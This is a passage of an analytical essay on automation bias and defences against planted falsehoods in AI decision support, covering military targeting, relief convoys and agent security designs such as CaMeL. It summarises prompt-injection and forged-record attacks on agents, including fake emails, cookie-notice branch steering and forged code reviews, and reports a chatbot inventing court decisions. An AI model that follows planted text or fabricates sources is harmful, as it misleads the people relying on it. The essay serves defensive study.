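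| Vehicle in Syria | A commander apparently took a real vehicle for a threat | A raid in progress | Watching the vehicle for longer |
| Lavender | Software reportedly marked the wrong people | Reportedly 20 seconds per person | Examining the evidence for each person |
| Flight 655 | The crew misread correct data | About seven minutes | Comparing successive altitude readings |
| *Mata v. Avianca* | A chatbot invented court decisions | Nearly seven weeks | Searching a full legal database |

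Events themselves left people little time only in the Syrian raid and on the *Vincennes*, and on the *Vincennes* the machine was right. For the Minab school and the invented cases, somebody could have made an easy check long before the decision. The people in charge largely chose the pace at Minab and in Gaza. This fits poorly with a simple version of the checking link, in which people would catch the errors if they had more time.

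Each person's belief that somebody else had checked explains several of the cases at least as well. LoDuca relied on Schwartz, who relied on ChatGPT. Readers of the ship report presumably relied on the analyst. At Minab, some staff reportedly relied on Maven, whose supplier said that finding faults in the intelligence was not its job. Time pressure may encourage this belief, because people in a hurry are glad to think a check is already done, but *Mata* shows that the belief can arise without time pressure.

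Six cases can't settle how much weight each explanation deserves. They are known because they caused deaths, embarrassed a court or nearly led to a battle. They leave out the hurried decisions that went well, so a catch rate calculated from them would be misleading. They can show that weak checking doesn't require a deadline, since one clear example is enough for that. We still need the experiments to find out whether deadlines make weak checking more common.

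### What an accident can show about an attack

A deliberate falsehood has to get into the system, change the answer and then survive whatever checks people make. Accidents mainly provide evidence about the last step. The Minab entry was wrong for about a decade and survived several reviews, and the report about the ship was not stopped until aircraft were in the air. Neither case shows how hard or expensive it would be for an enemy to edit a classified target database. In the formula for when an attack is worthwhile, the accidents are evidence about the catch rate *d*, but not about the attacker's cost *K* or the chance *s* that planted material changes the answer.

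Real failures may also understate the danger once an attacker has gained access. Most accidental errors probably involve sites that nobody is about to strike, but an attacker who wanted a clash between the US and China would act during a war and choose a Chinese ship and a cargo that the US military would feel obliged to stop.

The ship case also shows how a check that catches accidental errors can miss an attack. The officials reportedly found the error by going back to the underlying intelligence, which did not support the chatbot's conclusion. Suppose instead that a forger had added the nuclear components to the manifest and the chatbot had read the evidence correctly. Officials making the same check would have found the components listed and might well have let the boarding go ahead.

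To catch the forger, they would have needed evidence the forger did not control, such as a record from the port where the ship was loaded. Such evidence was easy to get at Minab. A recent satellite photograph would have shown the playground, regardless of whether an analyst had forgotten to update the entry or an enemy had altered it.

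## Which rules give people enough time and reason to check?

Comparing a recent photograph with a database entry takes minutes, but in the Iran campaign the process for checking the intelligence behind a target was optional. Rules can make such checks more likely by giving people more time or more reason to use the time they have. All of these rules reduce the AI's usefulness, some far less than others.

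### Limits on decisions per reviewer

The simplest rule is to assign people no more items than they can fully check, which for the relief analyst is 20 assessments a day. If the AI produces 60, the agency has to hire two more analysts, ask the AI for fewer assessments or act on 40 that nobody has checked. A busy agency will probably act on the unchecked assessments unless the rule forbids it.

US federal regulations already set such a limit for people who examine cervical smears under a microscope. Each person may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, and laboratories must not treat this maximum as a performance target. Without the second rule, a manager could easily turn the limit into a quota.

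The evidence that a limit on requests would help people check AI is indirect. Clinicians accepted a smaller share of reminders when they got more of them per appointment, and Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. But the testers missed most dangerous commands even at the start, so they would still have missed most of them with a limit of 20 requests.

A limit could make military targeting much slower. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that operators carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle. If there are three stages and each review takes 30 minutes, reviewing 1,000 targets would take 1,500 hours, or about 190 eight-hour shifts. With 19 reviewers, Central Command could review only about 100 targets a day, roughly the pace CSIS gives for the period before Maven. But ten people could review all 1,000 in four weeks,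 so for fixed buildings that planners know about in advance, the limit would cost a few salaries and cause very little delay.

The military value of the lost speed is also in some doubt. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, said that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. If he is right, a limit would reduce military effectiveness by less than the number of strikes it prevents suggests.

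### Holding acts that nobody can undo

A British bank normally has to complete a payment by the end of the next business day. Under the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024, it can take until the end of the fourth business day if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and needs time to contact the customer or somebody else. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and cover any resulting interest or late fees.

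This works well against an email that demands payment within the hour, because the bank no longer has to meet the criminal's deadline. The requirement for grounds also limits the harm to honest customers. Suppose that a fraudulent payment averages £10,000, that the bank uncovers half of the frauds it holds, and that a delay causes an honest customer £100 worth of trouble. Holding a payment is then worthwhile only if the chance of fraud is above about 2%. A bank that held every payment would do more harm than good, unless fraud were far more common than it is. However, somebody has to become suspicious before the bank can hold a payment, and a careful criminal tries to make the payment look routine.

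The main objection to mandatory delay is that waiting can kill people. If the convoy stays in the depot while the analyst reads, a town goes without clean water for longer. A clinician who waits for a second opinion on a transfusion may lose the patient. Waiting is as irreversible as acting in such cases, so it is a mistake to write a rule that assumes waiting is safe.

One reply is to make the rule depend on what people can undo, and on what waiting costs:

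| | Waiting does little harm | Waiting may cost lives |
|---|---|---|
| **People can undo the act** | Act, then check a sample: a refundable order for supplies | Act at once and keep checking: a convoy with a radio |
| **People cannot undo the act** | Hold until somebody has checked: a cryptocurrency payment, a strike on a fixed building | Check whatever fits into the time: a transfusion, an incoming missile |

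This works well for three of the four cells. It doesn't help much with the transfusion or the missile, where the only real improvement is to check beforehand, for example by testing the AI on similar cases.

Splitting a decision can sometimes move it out of that difficult cell. Suppose the two flooded towns share a road for the first 40 minutes. The convoy can leave on time, and the analyst can choose the town when the trucks reach the fork. At 6 minutes per report, the analyst can read six more reports by then, and neither town waits any longer for its supplies.

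A rule can also require a delay after something has gone wrong. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) argues that the US should require a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. A short pause after Minab would have given analysts time to look for other entries with the same fault while most of the first month's 13,000 targets were still standing. It would also have given Iran time to recover, so a commander would want to limit the pause to fixed targets with old intelligence.

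### Answering before the AI does

A delay gives people time, but they may spend it rereading the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. In an experiment about choosing healthier ingredients for meals, some participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, some had to wait while the AI appeared to work, and some saw its advice only if they asked for it. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance more than showing people the AI's explanations did.

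Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chose its design by asking users would probably pick a less effective one. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

A newer test by some of the same researchers, using the alien puzzles, suggests that answering before seeing the AI's advice still helps when people are hurried. But a first answer can also make people reject good advice, as the crew of the *Vincennes* rejected correct altitude readings.

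The relief analyst doesn't have time to read enough reports to form a proper first answer. The analyst can write down a guess about the bridges in a minute or two before opening the summary, but this helps only if they already know the valley.

### A second reviewer who hasn't seen the answer

A second reviewer can form the independent judgment instead. Two reviewers who each catch half of the AI's errors catch 75% between them, but only if they work separately. Hiding the AI's answer from the second reviewer also matters, because in the intensive-care experiment, the cases nurses got wrong after seeing a misleading prediction were often ones they handled easily on their own.

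The second reviewer needs to repeat only part of the task. A colleague could search for the answer to "Can trucks cross this bridge?" while the analyst reads the summary. This takes another person's time but doesn't delay the convoy.

The larger burden comes from settling disagreements. If the AI is right on 98% of bridges, the colleague is right on 90%, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree in 116 of 1,000 cases. The rule exposes 18 of the AI's 20 errors, but the colleague is wrong in the other 98 disagreements, about five out of six. Somebody has to settle all 116, and after a few weeks a manager may start siding with the AI by default, in which case the rule would no longer catch any of the AI's errors.

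An agency without the resources to do this for every answer could do it for a random tenth of them. It would catch few errors directly, but it would learn how many its ordinary checks were missing.

### Links to the evidence

Tracing the decisive claim to its sources raised the catch rate from 8% to 80% in the 40-report example without taking the analyst any longer. Requiring every decisive claim to link to its sources therefore seems to give the most benefit for the effort of any rule on this list, since it mainly takes some work from the developer.

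The links need to lead to source passages. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that military systems keep human-readable records of the AI's reasoning, which would help investigators afterwards. But such a record is a kind of explanation, and in the animal-fact experiment people missed more errors with an AI's explanation than with the relevant passages. Someone with 72 seconds to check a target would do better to look at the photograph and its date than to read the AI's reasoning.

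The links also have to stay with a claim when someone copies it into another document. The false report about the Chinese ship became more convincing when the analyst turned a chatbot's answer into a standard intelligence report. If the format had required a link from "nuclear components" to the intercepted message or manifest entry behind it, any reader could have checked the source, although most probably wouldn't have.

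A related idea is to show people less condensed information. In the hiring experiment in *Check the box!*, participants chose job applicants using an AI dashboard that showed either highly condensed or more detailed data. Those who saw the condensed data spent less time on that screen. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, and the researchers recommend giving decision makers less condensed data. That advice suits a recruiter who has plenty of time, but an analyst facing 40 reports needs condensed information, so links are the better compromise.

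### Warnings and drills

Before using the system, people in the same experiment read general information about it, a warning that it could make errors, or a reminder that they were responsible for the decision. The warning led people to check more, but the reminder did not.

The hiring result gives little reason to expect that accountability alone will make people check more carefully. This is a problem for a popular proposal, supported by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, to make a specific person in the chain of command accountable for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets. Naming someone may still be worthwhile, since that person could demand more staff or refuse to approve unchecked targets, and might fear punishment more than a volunteer in an experiment does.

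A warning is easy to give, but its effect probably wears off if the operator then sees 500 correct answers. The organisation can renew it with drills, in which it plants a known error in the AI's output, sees whether the operator catches it, and then explains what happened. In the studies mentioned earlier, people who had met errors in training checked more afterwards. Research on visual search also offers some support. Wolfe and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards.

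Drills also measure the catch rate, which approval logs can't. Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 answers and the agency plants another 20. If operators catch 16 of the planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. An agency would need months of drills to tell whether a new rule had raised the catch rate.

The main danger is that somebody acts on a planted error. A relief agency can stop a truck before it leaves the depot, but a false target in a live military system could get people killed if the person running the drill loses track of it. The military would therefore have to use a separate copy of the system, and operators may behave differently on a copy. The drill will also include only errors that the organisers thought of, and an attacker will try to find others.

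### The West Point experiment

The best-known evidence on military training comes from Kahn and colleagues, who tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. Everyone in the public group had been to university and was 25 or younger.

Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

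Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier cases in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. Of all these cases, including those where the AI was right, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of the same cases. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%.

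A rough calculation from these figures suggests that both groups rejected more than 80% of the *correct* advice that contradicted them. The cadets resisted nearly all advice, good and bad, probably because they answered first. This did limited harm in an experiment where the AI was right about half the time. With an AI that is right 98% of the time, an answer-first rule that had the same effect would lose most of the AI's benefit.

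The cadets switched answers in 8.5% of cases when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way, while the public switched about equally often either way. Paying attention to testing is generally sensible, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An attacker who corrupts the data behind a well-tested system also benefits from its good reputation.

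Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, claims more than the experiment supports, because the experiment did not train anyone. The cadets differed from the public in many other ways, including having chosen a military career, and they took the test after chatbots had become common. They were also better at the task. In practice rounds they were right 77% of the time, compared with 52% for the public, which is about what guessing would give. The difference in following bad advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but they could not adjust for everything. Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One more cautiously that the result suggests training "could be effective", and that cadets' training is probably not representative of the military as a whole.

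Testing this properly would be fairly easy. West Point could give a course on AI errors to a random half of a class and run the same experiment a few months later.

### Is a second AI an independent check?

Most of these rules take up people's time, so organisations will be tempted to have another AI do the checking. Whether this works depends on whether the two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose three AIs each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated. All three will be right 34.3% of the time and all three wrong 2.7%, so when they agree, they are right about 93% of the time. But if all three have read and believed the same planted report, their agreement is no evidence about the bridge.

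People seem to give a lot of weight to agreement among AIs. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people to make predictions, such as whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year, before and after seeing advice from one, three or five AIs. Each AI was right 70% of the time. In two of the three tasks, people were about three or four percentage points more accurate with three AIs than with one, and five AIs were no better than three.

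When two of three AIs gave the wrong answer about someone's income, people who had first answered correctly kept their answer 60% of the time. When all three AIs were wrong, people kept it only 21% of the time. The pattern was similar in the other two tasks. People also accepted correct advice in 90% of cases when the AIs were unanimous, compared with 46% when they disagreed, so unanimity did more good than harm when no attacker was involved. That benefit disappears if an attacker can mislead all the AIs at once, because they then agree on a wrong answer.

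Tsuchiya and Baba did not control when the AIs agreed, and cases that produce agreement may differ in other ways from cases that don't, so the comparison is weaker than one with random assignment. They also suggest showing people minority views. In panels of five, a single dissenter made people less likely to switch to the majority's answer in two of the three tasks, but it did not clearly improve their decisions. In the task about predicting reoffending, people who had disagreed with the majority ended up right 37% of the time with a dissenter and 67% without one.

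A second AI would be more useful if it had different evidence and a different question. It could look for a recent satellite image to check the claim that the bridge is down, instead of summarising the same 40 reports again. Encouragingly, AI models could recognise Zhu and colleagues' planted documents when asked about them one at a time, but the researchers had selected documents that models could recognise this way, and a real attacker's forgery could be harder to recognise.

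The US military seems to be trying something similar. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, relaying a Bloomberg report, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the Minab strike. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The military also added more public information and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. The Decoder reports that targeting experts had suggested an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could find anomalies for people to review.

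Albergotti describes an earlier practice in which human reviewers looked over targets and asked for software to compare satellite images if something seemed odd. A reviewer who noticed nothing never asked for the comparison. Now the software can look at every target first, and a person examines the odd ones.

The software could save analysts a lot of time. Suppose ten of 1,000 entries are out of date, and the software flags nine of those along with 5% of the up-to-date ones. Analysts would have about 59 entries to examine, which takes about 30 hours at half an hour each, compared with 500 hours for all 1,000. Staff may treat the lack of a flag on the tenth outdated entry as proof that it is up to date, as some reportedly did before Minab, although the software is now supposed to be making that check.

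Maven still can't correct the official databases. If an analyst rejects a target because it is a school, someone else may be shown the same entry the next month. Public sources also introduce new errors, since an enemy can try to protect an arms depot by getting it labelled as a clinic on an online map. The military has not published figures on whether the changes reduce mistakes, and The Yeshiva World reports that some defence officials and outside experts remain worried.

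### What the law requires

The most explicit legal duty to guard against automation bias is in the European Union's AI Act. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. When a system uses faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

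None of this applies yet, because an amending law that the EU published in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to take effect that August. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new timetable covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14. DLA Piper gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, law enforcement and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The Act doesn't cover systems that exist solely for military purposes.

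European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made solely by a machine. *Check the box!* cites legal scholars who argue that having a person passively approve the machine's choice does not satisfy this law, and that the person must actively assess the result.

The main US policy on military autonomy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, point out that it does not cover decision support systems, even those that generate targets, and want the Pentagon to add these systems. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval might not be enough as AI shortens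 the time available to intervene.

The laws of war still apply to decision support. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires armed forces to take all feasible precautions to verify their targets. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that when AI is part of targeting, this duty must include ensuring the AI is accurate and reliable. The US has never ratified the protocol, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. In a hurried battle there is room to argue about which precautions are feasible, but there is much less when planners had weeks to examine a fixed building.

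Neither Article 14 nor the Pentagon's directive sets a minimum time per decision or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. An agency could warn its analyst about automation bias, provide a button for overriding the AI, and still send three times as many assessments as the analyst has time to check. A court might decide that such oversight isn't "effective", but the agency wouldn't know until the court ruled.

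## Which rules reduce what an attacker can gain?

If the relief agency adopts none of the rules for better checking and the analyst accepts every answer, the catch rate is zero. The attacker can then expect a net gain whenever *s* × *G* > *K*. The agency can still protect itself by lowering *s* (the chance that planted material changes the AI's answer) or *G* (the attacker's gain), or by raising *K* (the cost of trying). Rescorla similarly describes the current best practice for AI agents as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do.

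### Caps on what one answer can trigger

Suppose the convoy has 12 trucks, and the attacker gains 100 if they all go to the wrong town, or about 8.3 per truck. With *s* = 0.3 and *K* = 5, as before, the attacker needs a gain above 16.7 to profit from an analyst who checks nothing. If the AI's answer can redirect only two trucks until somebody confirms the state of the bridge, the attacker can do no better than break even. A higher catch rate allows a looser cap:

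| Catch rate | Largest gain at which the attack does not pay | Trucks the AI's answer may redirect |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.7 | 2 |
| 8% (four random reports) | 18.1 | 2 |
| 50% | 33.3 | 4 |
| 80% (tracing the claim) | 83.3 | 10 |

If the AI is right about 95 bridges in 100, the cap delays the other ten trucks unnecessarily at those 95 bridges. A cap also does little against a state that spends 50 and values the result at 10,000. The agency would have to reduce that gain to 167, equivalent to a fifth of one truck.

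The agency can shorten the wait by choosing a first step that tests the claim. If the AI reports that the bridge is out, one truck can drive towards it anyway while the others take the road that both towns share. If the bridge is standing, the driver radios back before the others have gone far. A false report that the bridge is out was the hardest lie to detect because nobody would go to look, and this check exposes it. If the bridge is out, the check wastes one truck's journey.

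OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends asking what an agent's "maximum completed effect" is, meaning the most consequential thing it can do before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. It advises putting the limit as close as possible to the effect. For example, a payment system should refuse large payments itself, because telling the agent to keep payments small is a weak defence. Similarly, a coding agent can be allowed to propose a change but not to merge it.

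The guide also explains why a spending limit is not enough. In its example, an invoice-handling agent notices that a software subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and price are both within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. A spending limit also doesn't cover disclosure, which people can't always reverse. The guide gives no test results, and OpenAI sells agents, but the guide's reasoning doesn't depend on either.

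### When markets stop trading

American stock exchanges have had automatic limits on trading since 1988, the year after a severe crash. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%, with some exceptions late in the afternoon.

The false report of explosions at the White House in 2013 made the index fall by only about 1%, far too little to trigger a trading halt at 7%. A 15-minute halt would have outlasted the report without anyone having to check anything. The rule limits the damage from a huge panic, but not from false reports that cause smaller falls.

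People also change their behaviour when they expect a limit. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute trading halt when its main index of large companies fell 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. The index hit both limits on the first day, 4 January, and again on 7 January, when it fell from the first limit to the second within about a minute of trading resuming. Anyone who feared being unable to sell had a reason to sell at once. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam had described this problem in a 1994 theoretical model, in which traders who expect a halt trade earlier and so make price movements larger. The Chinese authorities suspended the rule after four days.

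Prices in China were already falling for other reasons, so the Chinese case isn't proof. In March 2020, American trading stopped four times after the index fell 7%, and the fall never went on to reach 13%. One possible reason is that the limits were six percentage points apart in the US and only two in China.

A relief agency could have the same problem. If it allows ten AI-supported diversions a day, an office that expects the allowance to run out by noon will submit its request early, with less checking. An attacker might even use up the allowance deliberately by sending ten false reports about unimportant bridges, so that a real emergency has to wait for manual approval.

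### Keeping outside text away from actions

Caps reduce *G*. Other rules reduce *s* by controlling what an AI can do after it reads something an attacker may have written.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send information out. An agent with all three can read a malicious email, follow its instructions and send the user's private files to the attacker.

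Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens this into a rule for developers. An unsupervised agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An email assistant could satisfy the rule by reading only messages from trusted senders, running in a test environment with no real data, or needing a person's approval before it sends anything to a new recipient, though each option gives up something the user presumably wanted.

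The relief analyst's system already satisfies the rule because it reads outside reports and the agency's own plans but leaves a person to send the trucks. The attack using the false bridge report still succeeds. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent misinformation in an agent's response, which it lists among the lower-consequence outcomes. It also acknowledges that users may blindly confirm a warning. In a decision support system, misinformation in the response can be all an attacker needs.

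CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, puts the separation inside the software. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted documents and returns values such as a date or an amount. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and can refuse an action if a value came from a disallowed source. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, planted text can alter a value the second model returns, but its instructions cannot reach the first model.

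In the convoy example, the program might use the reading model to check whether the bridge is open, then send the trucks to one town if the answer is yes and to the other if it is no. A hidden instruction to email the convoy's route to a stranger would do nothing, because the program has no step that sends email. A false report would still change the answer from yes to no and send the trucks to the other town.

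The agency could add a policy against redirecting trucks based on any value from an outside report, but that policy would block true reports as well as the false one.

### Security and finished tasks

Three recent experiments measured both sides of this trade-off, each using a different kind of planted material. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) planted instructions for teams of agents that delegate work to one another. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) forged records. In one attack, the body of an email contained text laid out like a second email from a trusted colleague. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) mostly planted false claims about the task the agent was already doing.

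| Experiment | Attacks that worked without a defence | With CaMeL | Tasks completed without a defence | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, instructions | 12.9% | 0.2% | Varied by model | 21.6 points lower, on a separate set of tasks |
| Choi and colleagues, forged records | 49.1% | 0% | 86.5% | 36.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, false claims | 17.0% | 1.3% | 95.3% | 13.3% |

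Peters-Gill and colleagues used a version of CaMeL with no policies about where values could come from, while Choi and colleagues got 0% attack success only with the strictest tracking. With no policies, 25% of the forged records still worked.

Some of the security comes from the agent doing less, since an agent that completed no tasks would resist almost any attack. In the experiment with false claims, CaMeL reduced successful attacks by 92% but also reduced completed tasks by 86%, so the number of successful attacks per completed task fell by only about half.

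Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures came from having to commit to a plan before seeing any data. When a search turned up something unexpected, an ordinary agent could take an extra step, but CaMeL could follow only the paths in its program. Stronger models write better programs, and the loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Those models were also the least vulnerable without CaMeL in this test. The planted instructions worked 1.5% of the time on Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5, although attackers who adapt to a particular model might do better.

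The few attacks that got past CaMeL in that experiment exploited the handover between agents. One agent read an infected web page and treated the text as untrusted, but then pasted it into its instructions to a second agent, which trusted them. When the agents had to pass such text through a separate channel, no attack succeeded.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a newer agent that decides, before reading any outside text, which outside values it will accept. It completed 65% to 75% of 16 banking tasks, depending on the model, compared with 37.5% for CaMeL with its policies switched on. These rates are imprecise because there were so few tasks. Attackers succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, but in about two-thirds of the pairings of task and attack, the agent's plan would never have included the step the attacker needed.

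Filtering out suspicious text before the agent reads it also helps. A filter that Zhang and colleagues tested reduced the success rate of attacks from 17.0% to 6.6%, and the agents still completed 98% of their tasks. Users can also reduce the risk by leaving less for the agent to decide, for example by asking "Is the northern bridge open?" instead of "Deal with the floods". *AutoDojo* (2026) found that attacks on one undefended model worked 66.7% of the time on the most open-ended banking tasks and 13.9% of the time on fully specified ones.

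### False facts that contain no instructions

The filter did much better against demands than against false statements of fact. In one case that Zhang and colleagues designed, an agent has to settle a refund using the shop's order record, which authorises $899.99, but the buyer wants $1,074.99. If the buyer's evidence demands that sum, the filter usually removes the demand, and across all the cases such attacks worked 2.4% of the time. If the evidence instead states that the authorised total is $1,074.99, it reads like ordinary data, and such statements still worked 12.1% of the time.

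The order record outranks the buyer, so software could solve the refund case by accepting the refund amount only from that record. Zhang and colleagues recommend this kind of check, but they exclude false claims from a source that has the authority to settle the question. They call these claims misinformation and note that detecting them usually takes independent evidence. The planted bridge report belongs in this group because the agency expects to learn about bridges from field reports.

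Other researchers have found the same limit. In both successful attacks on the agent that Garby and colleagues built, a user asked it to read a file and pay as the file instructed, but an attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. A fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could lead the agent to click through to an attacker's website, because the plan already included a step for closing cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering", and the false bridge report steers the convoy in the same way.

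Asking a person to approve the action doesn't reliably solve the problem. Choi and colleagues forged the record of a code review, and three coding agents asked for approval before merging the code. But the agents' explanations to the user relied on the forged record, so the merge looked safe.

### Two reports or two sources?

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can attach to a message. If field offices sign their reports, software can reject a forgery in a fraction of a second, even when the analyst has little time. An attacker must then steal a key or recruit someone who has one, which raises *K*. The signature proves who sent the report and that nobody has altered it, but a signed report that the bridge is down can still be false.

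Software outside the language model has to check the signature. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight models give to evidence, even when the claim is unproven. But requiring a signature on every report would shut out people without keys, such as a villager with a photograph of the river. The agency could let unsigned reports prompt a radio call but not redirect trucks.

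The agency can require two independent sources before it acts, to guard against a signed report that is wrong. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of corrupting each source. Two independent sources are both corrupted 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If both reports copy one origin, they are both wrong whenever the origin is, which is 10% of the time. If three pairs in ten share an origin and the agency can't tell which, its risk is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1% = 3.7%, nearly four times the 1% it expects when it treats every pair as independent.

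The rule can make an attack unprofitable even if nobody checks anything. Suppose a successful attack is worth 100, and the attacker must plant two reports at a cost of 5 each. If each has an independent 30% chance of being believed, the expected gain is 0.3 × 0.3 × 100 = 9, which is less than the cost of 10. But if other organisations copy the first report without being asked, the attacker only has to plant one, at a cost of 5 for an expected gain of 30. Even without copying, the margin is thin, and the attack could become profitable if believing one report makes the AI readier to believe the other.

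Copying is common in the news that relief agencies read. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language articles and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true figure is probably higher, because their sample lacked many of the matching articles.

The researchers then gave language models false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical reprints from different outlets. A note that the reprints came from one source made no clear difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the claims with three reprints and none when the note was added. But someone can only write such a note if they know the reports share a source, and rewording hides that. The researchers' text comparison recognised 92% of lightly edited copies but none of the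 600 that AI models had rewritten.

Showing the model only one report from each group of copies substantially reduced the share of lies it accepted. With a second test for rewrites, the share accepted by the model phi4 fell from between 57% and 67% to 9% for plain copies and 14% for rewrites. It was 34% when the rewrites added invented details. Metales and colleagues had no remedy for separate outlets that agree on the same lie without copying each other.

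The problem is easier to fix in field reports because the agency designs the form. It can ask who saw the bridge and when, and count two reports that name the same witness as one. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes software that works this way, upgrading a claim only when the supporting sources share no earlier origin. The paper's tests mainly confirm that the software applies the rule correctly once someone has recorded the origins.

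A rule that requires two sources is hard to meet in an emergency. If two field teams each independently have a 70% chance of reaching the bridge before the deadline, both get there only 49% of the time. In the other 51% of cases, the agency needs a default, such as keeping to its original plan. An attacker who benefits from that default can trigger it by jamming one team's radio, without forging anything.

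### Attacks that move elsewhere

Attackers can also learn from a limit which decisions to avoid. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some people split their deposits to avoid a report, which is itself a crime. An agency that requires a second signature on AI-supported orders above £10,000 should expect false invoices for £9,900.

A limit on each decision is weakest when one lie affects many decisions. Suppose six convoys rely on the same bridge database, and the AI can redirect only two trucks in each. A single false entry costs the attacker 5 and can redirect 12 trucks. The expected gain is 0.3 × 6 × 16.7 = 30, the same as from one convoy with no limit. The agency would do better to limit the total that can depend on one unconfirmed source. It can calculate that total only if the software records the source behind each answer.

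Attackers can change methods as well as targets. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 resisted nearly every planted instruction, but about half of the forged records fooled it. An attacker whose planted instructions no longer work can forge records instead.

An attacker who switches targets usually ends up worse off, though. If they expect a profit of 25 from the convoy and 8 from a fuel order, a cap that pushes them to the fuel order still removes 17 of their profit. Evidence from ordinary crime is fairly encouraging. In 2009, Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and lighting. They found signs of displacement in 26% of their observations, and signs that nearby places had also become safer in 27%. But somebody who writes false reports with a language model can try a new target within minutes, without having to travel to a new street as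 a burglar does.

How much a rule reduces an attacker's gain is also a poor guide to the harm that remains. A wrong fuel order may be worth little to a thief but still leave a clinic without power. If the agency caps only its urgent decisions, an attacker may instead target the uncapped reference database that staff consult when they aren't rushed.
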